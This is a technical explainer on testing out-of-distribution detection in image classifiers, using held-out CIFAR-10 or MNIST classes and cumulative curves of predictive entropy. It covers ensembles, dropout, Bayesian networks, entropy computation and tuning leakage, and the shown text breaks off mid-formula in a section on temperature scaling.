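# Testing out-of-distribution detection with held-out classes and cumulative curves of predictive entropy

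## Classifiers, unseen classes and where this test came from

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In a common test of a classifier, the experimenter removes some classes from a labelled dataset, trains the classifier on the rest, and then runs it on test images from both groups. A classifier with good uncertainty estimates should be less certain about images from the held-out classes. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when every class gets the same share. Plotting a cumulative curve of entropy for each group shows how far the two groups differ.

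The practical concern is that classifiers often receive inputs from unseen classes and don't flag them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but without a detector it will label the selfie as a dish. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis model may classify with high confidence a case that it should have passed to a doctor.

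### What a classifier puts out

An image classifier assigns each image one of K labels, and the list of labels is complete before training starts. The last layer of the network computes K numbers, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For logits o₁ to o_K, the probability of class j is

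p(j) = exp(o_j) / (exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)).

These K probabilities add up to one for any image. The formula assumes that every input belongs to one of the K classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) and much other work call the closed-world assumption. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) therefore write the output as a conditional probability, the chance of each class given that the image belongs to a known class. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses has no output for other objects, so when it receives a picture of a tractor, it divides all its probability among those three classes.

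A classifier could still divide the probability evenly when given an input from an unseen class, but Bendale and Boult (2015) reported in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. The softmax function helps explain why. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels out. An image that gives weak evidence for all three classes can therefore get the same prediction as one that gives strong evidence for all three. Increasing the differences between logits, however, can make the prediction much more confident. Multiplying the first set by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the top class's probability to 0.993.

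Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence they measured to this fast growth of the exponential. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The average probability of the predicted digit was 91% on random noise and 92% on notMNIST, a dataset of letters in various typefaces. Such numbers are plainly wrong as measures of confidence. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified familiar ones, so comparing groups can work even when the probability for a single image is misleading. The test with held-out classes depends on that comparison.

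### New classes and new conditions

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. This definition is very broad because a distribution of images can change in many ways. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

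In a semantic shift, the test data contain classes that the training data did not. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, for example through a different camera, more noise, or a different background or drawing style. A good classifier should still label a dog in a grainy photograph as a dog, perhaps with a little less confidence, but it has no correct label for an animal outside the K classes. Yang and colleagues therefore treat covariate shift mainly as a generalisation problem and semantic shift as the main concern of detection. They allow exceptions, such as a medical classifier that may have to refuse anything that departs from its training images.

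A single uncertainty score cannot distinguish new classes from a different look. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored several kinds of OOD input with detectors built on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The detectors separated each kind well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and attempts to sort the inputs by kind did much worse. The researchers also proved that when many different images share a score, shifting probability among them leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so two quite different sources of OOD images can produce identical histograms. Entropy is such a score, so high entropy on a foreign dataset may come from its new classes or merely its different look. The experimenter has to separate these causes in advance through the choice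 of images.

Taking the unseen classes from the same dataset as the known ones removes many differences unrelated to class, because both groups then share their source, resolution and most photographic habits. Backgrounds can still differ, since aeroplanes appear against the sky and frogs do not. The practice belongs to open-set recognition, a neighbouring field in which a model must classify images of the known classes and flag images of any other class. Yang and colleagues describe open-set recognition and OOD detection as "tackling the same problem" with different habits. Open-set researchers divide one dataset by class and discourage the use of additional training data, while OOD researchers take one dataset as known, use others as unknown, and often permit extra data. Vaze and colleagues prefer to use "open-set recognition" only for new classes and "OOD detection" for shifts of every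 sort. The test described here uses images of held-out classes as OOD inputs, so it concerns semantic shift under either usage.

### Uncertainty and the models that estimate it

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawled digit may be halfway between a 4 and a 9, and more training digits would not make it clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, such as training examples of a certain kind, and more data could reduce it. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty is prominent in regions of the input space that the training data barely cover, including OOD inputs. Inputs from an unseen class are a very clear example. The entropy of a prediction rises with either kind of uncertainty, so the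 predictions for a scrawled 4 and a letter of the alphabet may have the same entropy.

Most published uses of the test compare some of the following models.

- **A single network with weight decay** is the ordinary baseline. Training produces one set of weights, with a penalty (the weight decay) that keeps them small, and the prediction is one softmax output.
- **Dropout sampling** uses a network whose training switched off units at random. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to leave this switching on at test time, run the same image through the network several times and average the results.
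- **A deep ensemble** consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from its own random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of theirs.
- **A Bayesian neural network** has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed value for each. Predictions average over sets of weights drawn from that distribution, which for networks of any size is only an approximation to the one that Bayes' rule prescribes.

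All but the first rely on averaging, and Gal and Ghahramani illustrate why with a two-class problem. Far from the training data, the curve fitted by a single network may reach a large logit, which the softmax turns into a probability of almost 1. Many other curves fit the training data equally well but take different values far from it. Averaging the probabilities over all these curves gives a much less extreme probability there, and changes little near the data, where the curves agree.

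Suppose three networks trained on the ten digits are shown a picture of a letter. One gives probability 0.97 to a 3, another gives 0.97 to a 5, and the third gives 0.97 to an 8. Each prediction is nearly certain, but their average gives only about 0.33 to each of the three digits. If all three networks had given 0.97 to the 3, the average would also be 0.97, so averaging helps only if the networks' predictions differ on images of unseen classes.

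### The entropy histograms of 2016

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and one of their questions was whether the networks in an ensemble disagree on inputs from unseen classes. They presented the method at a workshop in 2016 and published the conference version in 2017. To show that ensembles do more than raise accuracy, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and computed the entropy of the predictions on the MNIST test digits and the letters of notMNIST. They drew a histogram of the entropies for each test set, repeated this for growing numbers of networks, and compared the results with dropout sampling.

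Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conceded that nobody has the true class probabilities for images of letters, but expected predictions on unseen classes to be "closer to uniform" than on known ones. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), by Louizos and Welling, went further and treated the uniform prediction as ideal, since no letter is a digit. It is sensible to want either result, but neither follows from how these networks learn, because every training image has a label among the K classes and the training loss never rewards an even spread for an image that has none. Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee either result. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues remark that even the exact Bayesian solution need not be robust when unknown classes turn up.

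On the digits, both methods gave low entropies, as they should. On the letters, adding networks to the ensemble raised entropy much faster than adding samples to dropout did. Part of the dropout histogram stayed near zero, so the averaged prediction for some letters was still almost certain. Adversarial training, which also trains on copies of the images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, raised the ensemble's entropies further.

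The networks' predictions in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. An image from an unseen class can still look like a good example of a known class, so it is hard to call this a failure of the method.

The conference version added two more pairs. In one, the networks were trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the unseen images came from CIFAR-10. In the other, they were trained on the dog breeds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the unseen images were its non-dog images. Predictions on the unseen classes again became less certain as the ensemble grew.

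Typeface letters differ from handwritten digits in style as well as in class, and pictures of ships and frogs differ from pictures of house numbers in nearly everything, so both experiments mix covariate and semantic shift. Only the ImageNet experiment divides a single dataset by class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took that division from *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). Vinyals and colleagues had used it there in the opposite direction, training a model on everything except dogs and then testing whether it could learn 118 classes of dog from one example each. They called this the harder of their two set-ups, and their results support that. In five-way choices from a single example, a standard image classifier's features gave 87.6% accuracy when the 118 new classes were a random selection and 59.8% when they were dogs. This task differs from detection, but the gap is an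 early sign of how much results can depend on which classes one leaves out.

When Louizos and Welling repeated the notMNIST task with a small convolutional network instead of the fully connected one, an ensemble of ten no longer showed an advantage over dropout sampling. They suspected that ensembles needed more tuning on that design. They also shaped the later form of the test by replacing the histograms with cumulative curves and by hiding five of CIFAR-10's ten classes to create unseen classes within one dataset.

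Entropy plots soon became routine. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) took its histograms from an established literature of such tests, and recent papers still use predictive entropy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses it as one of its two baseline scores, and *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) applies it to telescope images. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) plots smoothed entropy distributions twice, over the full possible range and in a narrow window from 0 to 0.12, where very confident predictions lie.

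### The test from start to finish

In the form that grew out of this work, the test runs as follows.

1. The experimenter picks a labelled dataset and divides its classes into known classes and held-out classes. One such division is a class split.
2. The classifier trains on images of the K known classes only, and has K outputs.
3. The trained classifier receives test images of both groups, none of which occurred in training. For each image it gives a predictive distribution over the known classes, averaged over networks or samples where there are several.
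4. The experimenter computes the entropy of each predictive distribution. It lies between 0 and ln K, which is about 1.61 for five known classes and 2.30 for ten.
5. For each group, the experimenter draws the empirical cumulative distribution function (empirical CDF), a curve that gives, for every entropy value, the share of test images at or below it. Many confident predictions make a curve climb early, so the curve for the held-out classes should climb later than the curve for the known ones.
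6. A detection score condenses the two curves into one number. The usual choice is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of a held-out class has higher entropy than a randomly chosen image of a known class, with ties counting half.

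## Holding out classes: how the split is made

CIFAR-10 is a common choice for this test because it is small and its ten classes are easy to tell apart by eye. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (2025) describes it as having 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of vehicles and animals, at 32 by 32 pixels. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

### The procedure

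With CIFAR-10 as the example, the experimenter does the following.

1. Choose the known classes. Taking airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer makes K = 5 and leaves dog, frog, horse, ship and truck as the held-out classes. This choice should come before any training, because someone who tries several splits may end up reporting the most flattering one.
2. Delete every image of a held-out class from the training data and from the validation data, which are the labelled images set aside for choosing settings. This leaves 25,000 images for the two purposes together. Any average used to normalise pixel values should also come from these images only.
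3. Renumber the labels. Alibaba's image library EasyCV, for example, lists the CIFAR-10 classes alphabetically, from 0 for airplane to 9 for truck. The five known classes above already have the numbers 0 to 4. If dog to truck were the known classes, their labels would have to change from 5–9 to 0–4, because a network with five outputs has no output number 7.
4. Train a network with K outputs from random starting weights. A network pretrained on a larger collection may already have learned from pictures of dogs and trucks.
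5. Choose all settings, such as the dropout rate or the length of training, by results on validation images of the known classes.
6. Run the finished network on the 5,000 test images of the known classes and the 5,000 test images of the held-out classes, and compute the entropy of each prediction.

Renumbering the labels of the five training classes lets the network have five outputs instead of ten. With ten outputs, training would push the five unused probabilities towards zero, since no training image has their labels, but the network could still assign them some probability for an image of a truck. The maximum entropy would also be ln 10 instead of ln 5, so the curves would not be comparable with those of a five-output network.

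Each new split requires training a new network, or five new networks for an ensemble of five. Removing five outputs from a network trained on all ten classes is another shortcut that doesn't work, because the earlier layers have already learned to recognise the held-out classes.

### The five hidden classes of 2017

Louizos and Welling used the same split as the example, hiding dog, frog, horse, ship and truck and training on the other five classes. Their network was a large version of LeNet, a convolutional design from 1998, with 192 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 hidden units in the fully connected part. They compared dropout sampling, a deep ensemble of five networks, three Bayesian neural networks and a single network trained with weight decay. At test time they used 100 samples to estimate each predictive distribution.

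Two of the Bayesian networks gave each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution. They differed in their prior, the distribution that the weights are assumed to have before training. One had a normal prior, and the other had a log-uniform prior, which in practice removes most weights from the network.

The third was Louizos and Welling's own method, multiplicative normalizing flows. It multiplies the mean values of the weights by random factors, each shared by a group of weights, such as all those leaving one unit, so the weights in a group vary together. The factors come from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one. They designed the method to approximate the exact Bayesian distribution more closely.

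The error rates on test images of the known classes were 16% for both dropout and the new method, 21% for the ensemble, 22% for the simple Bayesian network with the normal prior, 23% for the one with the log-uniform prior and 24% for weight decay. Random guessing would give an error rate of 80%.

Louizos and Welling then plotted the empirical CDF of entropy for the hidden classes. The network with weight decay was the most overconfident. Dropout and the ensemble had similar curves, and so did the three Bayesian networks. The new method was therefore more accurate than the two simpler Bayesian networks and about as uncertain on the hidden classes. They describe it as the better trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty, which seems fair.

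This result is less clear-cut than the one with typeface letters, where the new method had plainly higher entropies than the rest and the network with the log-uniform prior was overconfident. The researchers suspected that this network had lost so many weights that too little variation remained to produce uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 it lost even more of its convolutional weights (94.9% and 99.8% in the two layers, against 62% and 95.2% on the digits), yet its uncertainty was similar to that of the other Bayesian networks. Either the explanation is incomplete or it holds only for some data.

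The plot also has no curve for the known classes, so readers can't tell whether a method has high entropy on trucks in particular or on all images. The error rates help only a little, because a network could give its top class a probability of 0.6 on every image and still be right 84% of the time.

### The 2018 repetition and its class lists

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) used the same set-up, including the large LeNet, to test a different kind of network. Instead of using a softmax, this network computes a non-negative number for each class, called the evidence for that class. Adding one to each number and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With five classes and no evidence, every class gets 0.2 and the entropy is at its maximum of 1.61. With evidence of 45 for one class and none for the others, that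 class gets 46/50 = 0.92, the others get 0.02 each, and the entropy is about 0.39. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, so that an image the network cannot classify should get a nearly uniform prediction.

The new network had much higher entropies on the held-out classes than the six methods from 2017, and its accuracy on the known classes was 83%. Later work has questioned what its uncertainty means. A simpler problem is that the paper does not make clear which classes were known.

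Sensoy and colleagues write that they trained on "the first five categories", which they list as dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They tested uncertainty on the last five, which they list as airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer. This reverses both the 2017 split and CIFAR-10's own order. But the accuracies they report for the six older methods match the earlier error rates exactly.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%), Louizos and Welling | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), Sensoy and colleagues | MNIST error (%), Louizos and Welling | MNIST accuracy (%), Sensoy and colleagues |
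|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 24 | 76 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Dropout | 16 | 84 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 21 | 79 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Bayesian, normal prior | 22 | 78 | 0.9 | 99.1 |
| Bayesian, log-uniform prior | 23 | 77 | 0.9 | 99.1 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 16 | 84 | 0.7 | 99.3 |

All twelve pairs add up to 100. Six networks trained on frogs and ships are very unlikely to match, to the percentage point, six networks trained on cats and deer. The accuracies of the older methods were therefore probably measured on the 2017 split, and may come straight from the 2017 paper.

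It is still unclear which split produced the curves. Sensoy and colleagues may have used the 2017 split throughout and swapped the two class lists when writing. Or they may have trained on dog to truck, as they write, and reused only the older accuracies. In that case, their 83% and the older 84% are results on different tasks.

Sensoy's notebook *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* doesn't resolve this, because it is a demonstration on MNIST. Its softmax network and its first evidential network reach 98.9% and 98.8% accuracy on the test digits, below the 99.4% and 99.3% in the paper, so the notebook is probably a simplified version of the original code. Running both splits would help anyone comparing a new method with the 2018 curves.

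### Other ways to divide the classes

The five-and-five split has stayed in use. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) trained a much larger network, a WideResNet, on the first five CIFAR-10 classes. They drew entropy histograms for both the known and the held-out classes, a comparison missing in 2017. Their method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training and averages predictions over weights sampled from that Gaussian.

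Maddox and colleagues measured the difference between the two histograms with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and grows as they separate. It was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for a single network with ordinary training and 3.04 for dropout. They write that SWAG and dropout did best, but the ordinary network beat dropout on this measure. The measure and the network differ from those of 2017, so this doesn't overturn the earlier ranking, but it suggests that a ranking based on the held-out classes alone may change once the known classes are included.

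At the other extreme, the experimenter holds out a single class, as *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) does with CIFAR-10's trucks. Its method passes the classifier's output to a diffusion model, which estimates how likely that output is for the image. The classifier was rarely overconfident in a wrong class. When it was, as it was for one truck image, the estimated likelihood was much lower than for confident correct predictions.

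With nine known classes, the maximum entropy rises to ln 9, about 2.20, and the test set has 9,000 images from known classes and 1,000 from the unseen class. A complete version of this design uses ten classifiers, each trained with a different class left out. This takes more compute, but it shows how much the result depends on which class is left out.

Splits of unequal size are also possible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trains on the MNIST digits 0 to 5 and treats 6 to 9 as unseen. It scores each image using the image's distance to the boundaries between classes. The paper uses pretrained networks for its experiments on larger datasets, but the digit split required training a new one, a small three-layer convolutional network. This extra training is probably one reason why class splits are most common on small datasets.

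ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, so they can be split by branch. All dog breeds belong to one branch, for example, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used dogs as the known classes and everything else as unseen. The known classes in that split are very similar to one another, while most unseen images look nothing like them. A random split of the same classes would put some terriers on each side and would probably be harder. Two experiments can therefore hold out the same number of classes from the same dataset and still differ greatly in difficulty.

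The classes can also be attributes, such as age, instead of kinds of object. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In one test, the class label is age, and the detector has to find faces with unseen labels within a single style. Entropy is one of the five scores used. Because age changes gradually, a face just outside a known age group may look almost the same as one just inside it, whereas object classes such as trucks and deer are clearly distinct.

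### One dataset or two

Instead of splitting the classes, one can train on all classes of one dataset and take the unseen images from another. This method keeps the full classifier, requires only one round of training, and remains common. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, trains on CIFAR-10 and computes entropy scores for images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

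Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 86.2% with the ordinary loss and 87.2% with the new one. Against SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, it was 88.4% and 94.9%. So the new loss gains one point when the unseen images look much like the training images, and 6.5 points when they look very different. Testing only on SVHN would have suggested a large improvement on unseen classes. Part of that improvement may be a response to the different look of the images, and these results don't measure how much.

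A class split removes much of this ambiguity, because both groups of images share their origin and format. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) make this argument for road traffic data. They divide one collection of driving scenarios into seen and unseen parts by traits such as road layout, which they argue makes the chosen trait "the only variation". In a control with a uniform split, the error in a vehicle's predicted final position was on average only 0.6% higher on the test data than on the validation data. In a class split, test images of the known classes serve as a similar control, because they show how the network behaves on new images when the classes have not changed.

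In photographs, held-out classes can differ from the training classes in background as well as in object. A network could respond to an unfamiliar background, and the test would count this as detecting an unfamiliar object. These differences are still much smaller than those between wildlife photographs and house numbers.

When the known and held-out classes come from a single dataset, they also share one set of labels. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* points out that in CIFAR-10, automobile covers only cars and truck covers only tractor-trailers, which reduces the overlap between the two. A held-out truck is therefore not also an automobile. With two datasets, the experimenter has to check that the second contains no objects from the known classes, because a confident and correct prediction for such an object would count as a failure.

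Held-out classes tend to be harder to detect than images from other datasets. *UQGAN* (2022) compares several sources of unseen images for a classifier of the first five CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC of entropy was 73.3% against LSUN (photographed scenes) and 71.2% against SVHN (house numbers), but only 64.6% against the other five CIFAR-10 classes (chance is 50%). A deep ensemble reached 78.0%, 72.0% and 66.9% respectively. Some of the gap presumably arises because images from the same dataset look alike, but some must also come from the classes themselves, because a dog resembles a cat far more than a house number does.

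However, the split removes half the classes and half the training images, so nobody would use the resulting network in practice. Its uncertainty is evidence about the training method, but only indirect evidence about the ten-class classifier that the same method would produce.

### Tuning on the known classes only

Even when the held-out images are absent from the training data, they can influence the network if the experimenter uses them to choose its settings. Suppose someone trains 20 networks with different dropout rates and weight penalties, compares their entropy curves for the held-out classes, and keeps the network with the best curve. The held-out classes have then determined the settings, so the final curve no longer describes behaviour on classes that played no part in building the model.

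Part of the resulting gain is luck. The ordinary networks in *Generative Cross-Entropy* averaged an AUROC of 88.4% against SVHN, with a standard deviation of 3.43 points across runs that differed only in random seed. If such scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would on average score about 93.7%, or 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Picking that run would close most of the gap to the new loss without any change of method. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a few very bad runs account for much of the spread, but it would still be large enough to mislead.

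The other part is real but narrow, since some settings may suit only these five held-out classes. A practitioner cannot select settings this way, because the unseen classes that matter in use are not available beforehand.

Navarro and colleagues prevent this by training and validating only on the seen part of the data and keeping the unseen part for the final test. For a classifier, this means choosing settings by accuracy or log-likelihood on validation images of the known classes. Log-likelihood is the better choice here because it depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted labels, and so penalises confident mistakes. Fixed defaults also help by leaving less to tune. For example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks and adversarial changes of 1% of the input range.

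Readers often can't easily tell whether a published experiment followed the rule. Louizos and Welling limited the spread of the weight distributions to 0.5 on MNIST, where they used an ensemble of ten networks and adversarial changes of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 0.4, five networks and changes of 0.1. They explain that limiting the spread helps training avoid poor solutions, a reason unrelated to the held-out classes, but they don't report which data they used to choose the values. Sensoy and colleagues chose among three loss functions based on "empirical findings" that two of them gave excessive belief to some classes and were less stable. This would be a leak only if they saw it on the held-out classes. Neither paper shows any sign of misconduct, and few readers in 2017 and 2018 would have asked which data guided these choices.

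The rule's drawback is that validation images of known classes contain no direct information about entropy on unseen ones. Two settings with the same log-likelihood may give quite different entropies on an unseen class such as trucks, and the experimenter has to choose between them without knowing which works better there. One solution is to divide the classes into three groups. With CIFAR-10, five classes could be known, two could serve as unseen classes during tuning, and three could be reserved for the final test. Since three classes are few, it would be sensible to repeat the experiment with the groups exchanged.

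Leakage can also build up across a whole field. Work from 2017, 2019 and 2022 divides CIFAR-10 into its first and last five classes, and work from 2018 uses either the same split or its reverse. Researchers who know the earlier curves will tend to develop and publish methods that do well on this split, even if each of them tunes correctly. A simple check is to test the method on a new split, drawn at random after the method is final.

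## Computing predictive entropy

Take a predictive distribution that gives probability p_k to known class k. Its predictive entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where the sum runs over the K known classes and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −ln p_k says how surprising class k would be as the true label. It is 0 for a class with probability 1 and about 2.30 for a class with probability 0.1. Entropy is the average of these surprises, weighted by the model's own probabilities. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) the non-zero terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so H = 0.802.

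The maximum entropy, ln K, is 1.609 for five known classes and 2.303 for ten. An even split over any m classes has entropy ln m, so e^H is roughly the number of classes over which the predicted probability is spread. An entropy of 0.802 corresponds to about 2.2 classes.

### Units and the number of classes

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that base 2 is typical, but Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use the natural logarithm, as does most work on this test. Entropy in base 2 is 1.443 times as large as in natural units. A uniform prediction over five classes has an entropy of 2.32 in base 2, and one over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30 in natural units, so a reader can't interpret a value of 2.3 on a plot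 without knowing the base.

Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln K, removes the effect of the logarithm's base and puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensoy and colleagues did this when they measured entropy on deliberately altered images, dividing by ln 10 for MNIST and by ln 5 for their five CIFAR-10 classes. The scaled values still aren't equivalent across the two tasks, because probability divided evenly between two classes gives 43% of the maximum when K = 5 but 30% when K = 10. Within one class split, changing the base or dividing by ln K doesn't affect the AUROC, because either one multiplies every entropy by the same number.

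### Average first, then take the entropy

An ensemble or a sampled network produces M probability vectors for each image. Predictive entropy is the entropy of their class-by-class average. Applying the entropy formula to each vector first and then averaging the M results gives a different quantity, the average member entropy.

The entropy of the averaged prediction can be much higher than the average of the members' entropies. The three digit networks from the beginning each assign 0.97 to a different digit. If each spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over the other nine digits, each has an entropy of 0.20, and so the average is also 0.20. The averaged prediction assigns about 0.33 to each of three digits and has an entropy of 1.23. Code that computes the entropies before averaging would therefore report low uncertainty even though the networks disagree.

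Averaging the logits before the softmax is another mistake, and gives an entropy of 1.89 in this example. The entropy is higher because averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, which greatly lowers the probabilities of the three favoured digits and leaves more for the other seven.

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) calls the entropy of the averaged prediction the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty, although no measure was best for every task in the paper's experiments.

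### Splitting the entropy in two

The gap between the two quantities has a meaning of its own. Write p_k^(m) for the probability that member m gives to class k, and q_k for the average over members. Since q_k is itself an average, the predictive entropy is

H(q) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_k^(m) ln q_k.

Now replace ln q_k by ln p_k^(m) − ln(p_k^(m)/q_k), which is the same number. The sum falls into two parts:

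H(q) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m)) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_k^(m) ln(p_k^(m)/q_k).

The first part is the average member entropy. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one knew which member was right. Because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, the predictive entropy is never below the average member entropy, and the two are equal only when all members give the same prediction. For a single network, the mutual information is zero.

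Suppose K = 5 and the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Its entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, regardless of which individual predictions were averaged.

| Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), half (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
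| Half are certain of class 1, half of class 2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three rows fall at the same point on an entropy curve. Many researchers interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, the top row represents an ambiguous image and the bottom row an unfamiliar one. Wimmer and colleagues dispute the interpretation, and the algebra, which is undisputed, does not settle how well it holds on real images. Either way, a test that uses only predictive entropy cannot distinguish ambiguity from disagreement between members.

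### Entropy and the maximum softmax probability

The common alternative to entropy is the largest probability in the prediction, with a low maximum meaning high uncertainty. With two known classes the two scores always rank images in the same order, because both depend only on how far the larger probability is from one half. With more classes they can disagree:

| Prediction | Maximum probability | Entropy |
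|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.228 |

The upper prediction is more uncertain if we measure by maximum probability, but the lower one is more uncertain if we measure by entropy. Maximum probability doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is distributed, whereas entropy reflects the fact that the upper prediction rules out three classes. Neither ranking is obviously right for an image of a held-out class, because a truck, for example, might look a bit like every known class or exactly halfway between two of them.

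Entropy and maximum probability have less room to disagree as predictions become more confident. With K = 5 classes, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.673 to 1.228 when the maximum probability is 0.6, but it must be between 0.056 and 0.070 when the maximum is 0.99. This fits the finding in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that entropy was not significantly better than maximum probability for ordinary, overconfident networks but helped a good deal for networks whose training loss produced high-entropy outputs.

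The measured differences between entropy and maximum probability are modest. Malinin and Gales trained a standard network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on other datasets. Switching from maximum probability to entropy raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 90.8% on house numbers, from 89.8% to 91.4% on LSUN scenes, and from 87.5% to 88.7% on TinyImageNet, a set of small object photographs. Maximum probability was slightly better at finding the network's own mistakes on CIFAR-10 (92.4% against 92.3%). *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared the two scores on ImageNet classifiers, using unseen classes at eleven levels of severity, and the median network did better with entropy at every level except 7 to 9. Comparisons between methods should use the same score, because a gain of about one point could come from the choice of score alone.

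### What the softmax leaves out

Both scores use the softmax output, which is the same for logits of 2, 1 and 0 as for logits of −8, −9 and −10. Entropy therefore depends on the differences between logits but not on their overall level.

That level could be useful if images of held-out classes tended to produce low logits for every known class. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps it by scoring each image with the energy, −ln Σ exp(o_k), which is −2.41 for the first set of logits above and 7.59 for the second. The paper compares a familiar image with one of a house number. Their maximum probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, and their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The energies are much further apart, but the AUROC depends only on order, and both scores order the images correctly, so this pair doesn't show that energy detects better. Energy did outperform the maximum probability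 in the paper's experiments.

One reason to be wary of the logits' overall level is that ordinary training leaves it undetermined, as Malinin and Gales point out. The loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits for an image shift up or down together. Anything the level reveals about unfamiliar images is therefore a by-product of training, though it can still be useful. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the largest logit, which retains the level, often performs about as well as the maximum probability on CIFAR-10 but can be substantially better with as many classes as ImageNet has.

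### What temperature does

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Experimenters usually fit T on labelled validation images to make the probabilities better calibrated. Scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so the accuracy stays the same. Experimenters who have only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total.

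Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that a higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a prediction. In terms of T, their derivative is

dH/dT = V / T³,

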